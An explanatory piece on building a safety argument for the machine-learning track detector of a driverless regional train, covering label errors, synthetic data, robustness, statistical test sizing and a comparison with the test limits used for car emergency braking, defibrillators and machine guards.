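The research project safe.trAIn set out to build a safety argument for a driverless regional train. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through part of it for the track detector, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. It covers three concerns: wrong labels in the data, problems with synthetic data and a lack of robustness. For each concern, the team explains why it matters for the train, breaks it down into goals, derives verifiable requirements, applies measures and collects evidence that the detector meets the requirements.

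Labels need their own requirement, as a hypothetical example shows. If labellers draw the rails 5 pixels too far to the left in the image from the camera described above, the marked track is 70 centimetres out of place at 550 metres. A person standing on the right-hand rail could then appear to be beside the track, and the system would ignore an obstacle it had detected correctly.

The method's stated aim is to demonstrate that these concerns are absent, but tests can't demonstrate that. They can only support weaker claims, such as an upper limit on the rate of wrong labels. As with a car's detector, meeting the component's requirements also doesn't establish a miss rate for the whole train.

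Synthetic data belongs on the list because real obstacles are scarce. If a train meets one every 500,000 km, collecting 299 encounters would take about 150 million km, or about 1,000 years for a train that runs 150,000 km a year. Staging them on a closed line is feasible. At one run every 20 minutes, 299 runs take about 100 hours, but 20 conditions with 299 runs each would occupy the line for about 250 eight-hour days. Much of the difficulty is in recognising a small object far away, so testers can do some of the work by placing the camera 550 metres from a dummy in different weather, without moving a train.

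*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* relies on redundant, independently failing channels to lower the probability of a missed obstacle. Haze across half a kilometre could undermine that independence by degrading a camera and a lidar at the same time.

In 2023 railways had no approved standard for certifying such trains. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), also from safe.trAIn, reported that no available safety standard described how to develop or assure safety-critical learned systems. It proposed a process that combines continuous development with verification and safety assessment, so a retrained model goes through assessment again.

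### Which methods carry over

| | Emergency braking | Defibrillator | Machine guard | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Imminent collision; rare for each car | Shockable rhythm; rare for each wearer, common in the population | Person enters the danger zone; can happen many times a day | Obstacle on the train's own track; rare |
| Cost of a miss | Pedestrian hit at up to full speed | Late shock or none, often fatal | Serious injury | Collision, possibly derailment |
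| Cost of a false activation | Possible rear-end collision | Pain, possibly a fatal rhythm | Lost production | Delay, falls on board |
| Source of test cases | Track runs, fleet data, simulation | Recorded ECGs | Test rod for a light curtain; varied people for a camera | Staged obstacles, synthetic images |
| Acceptance limit | US standard: no contact in any run | Separate limits for each rhythm | Depends on the assessed risk | No approved standard in 2023 |
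| Rare conditions outside the usual tests | Dusk, rain, low sun | Children, rare rhythms, strong compressions | Odd postures, hidden bodies, unusual clothing | Haze, bends, small objects far away |

The same statistics apply in each of these fields. A team can calculate how many clean demands a limit requires, count people or encounters instead of frames, and choose a decision threshold on data not used for training. An average can also hide poor performance on fine VF, just as it can hide poor performance on pedestrians in fog.

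Sectors differ in what counts as a demand, how they balance the two errors, and how useful recordings are. ECG recordings are much more useful than recordings of street or railway scenes. Single worst-case tests transfer only to sensors that work on a simple physical principle, such as the light curtain.

Carmakers and railways could copy the form of the AHA limits, with a minimum number of independent recordings and a separate limit for each condition. The rows without a limit may be the most useful part. A manufacturer has to test fine VF and publish the result even though no result counts as a failure, which is how we know that one approved algorithm recognised only 56 per cent of it. A carmaker would need 25 track runs to fill a similar row for pedestrians at dusk.
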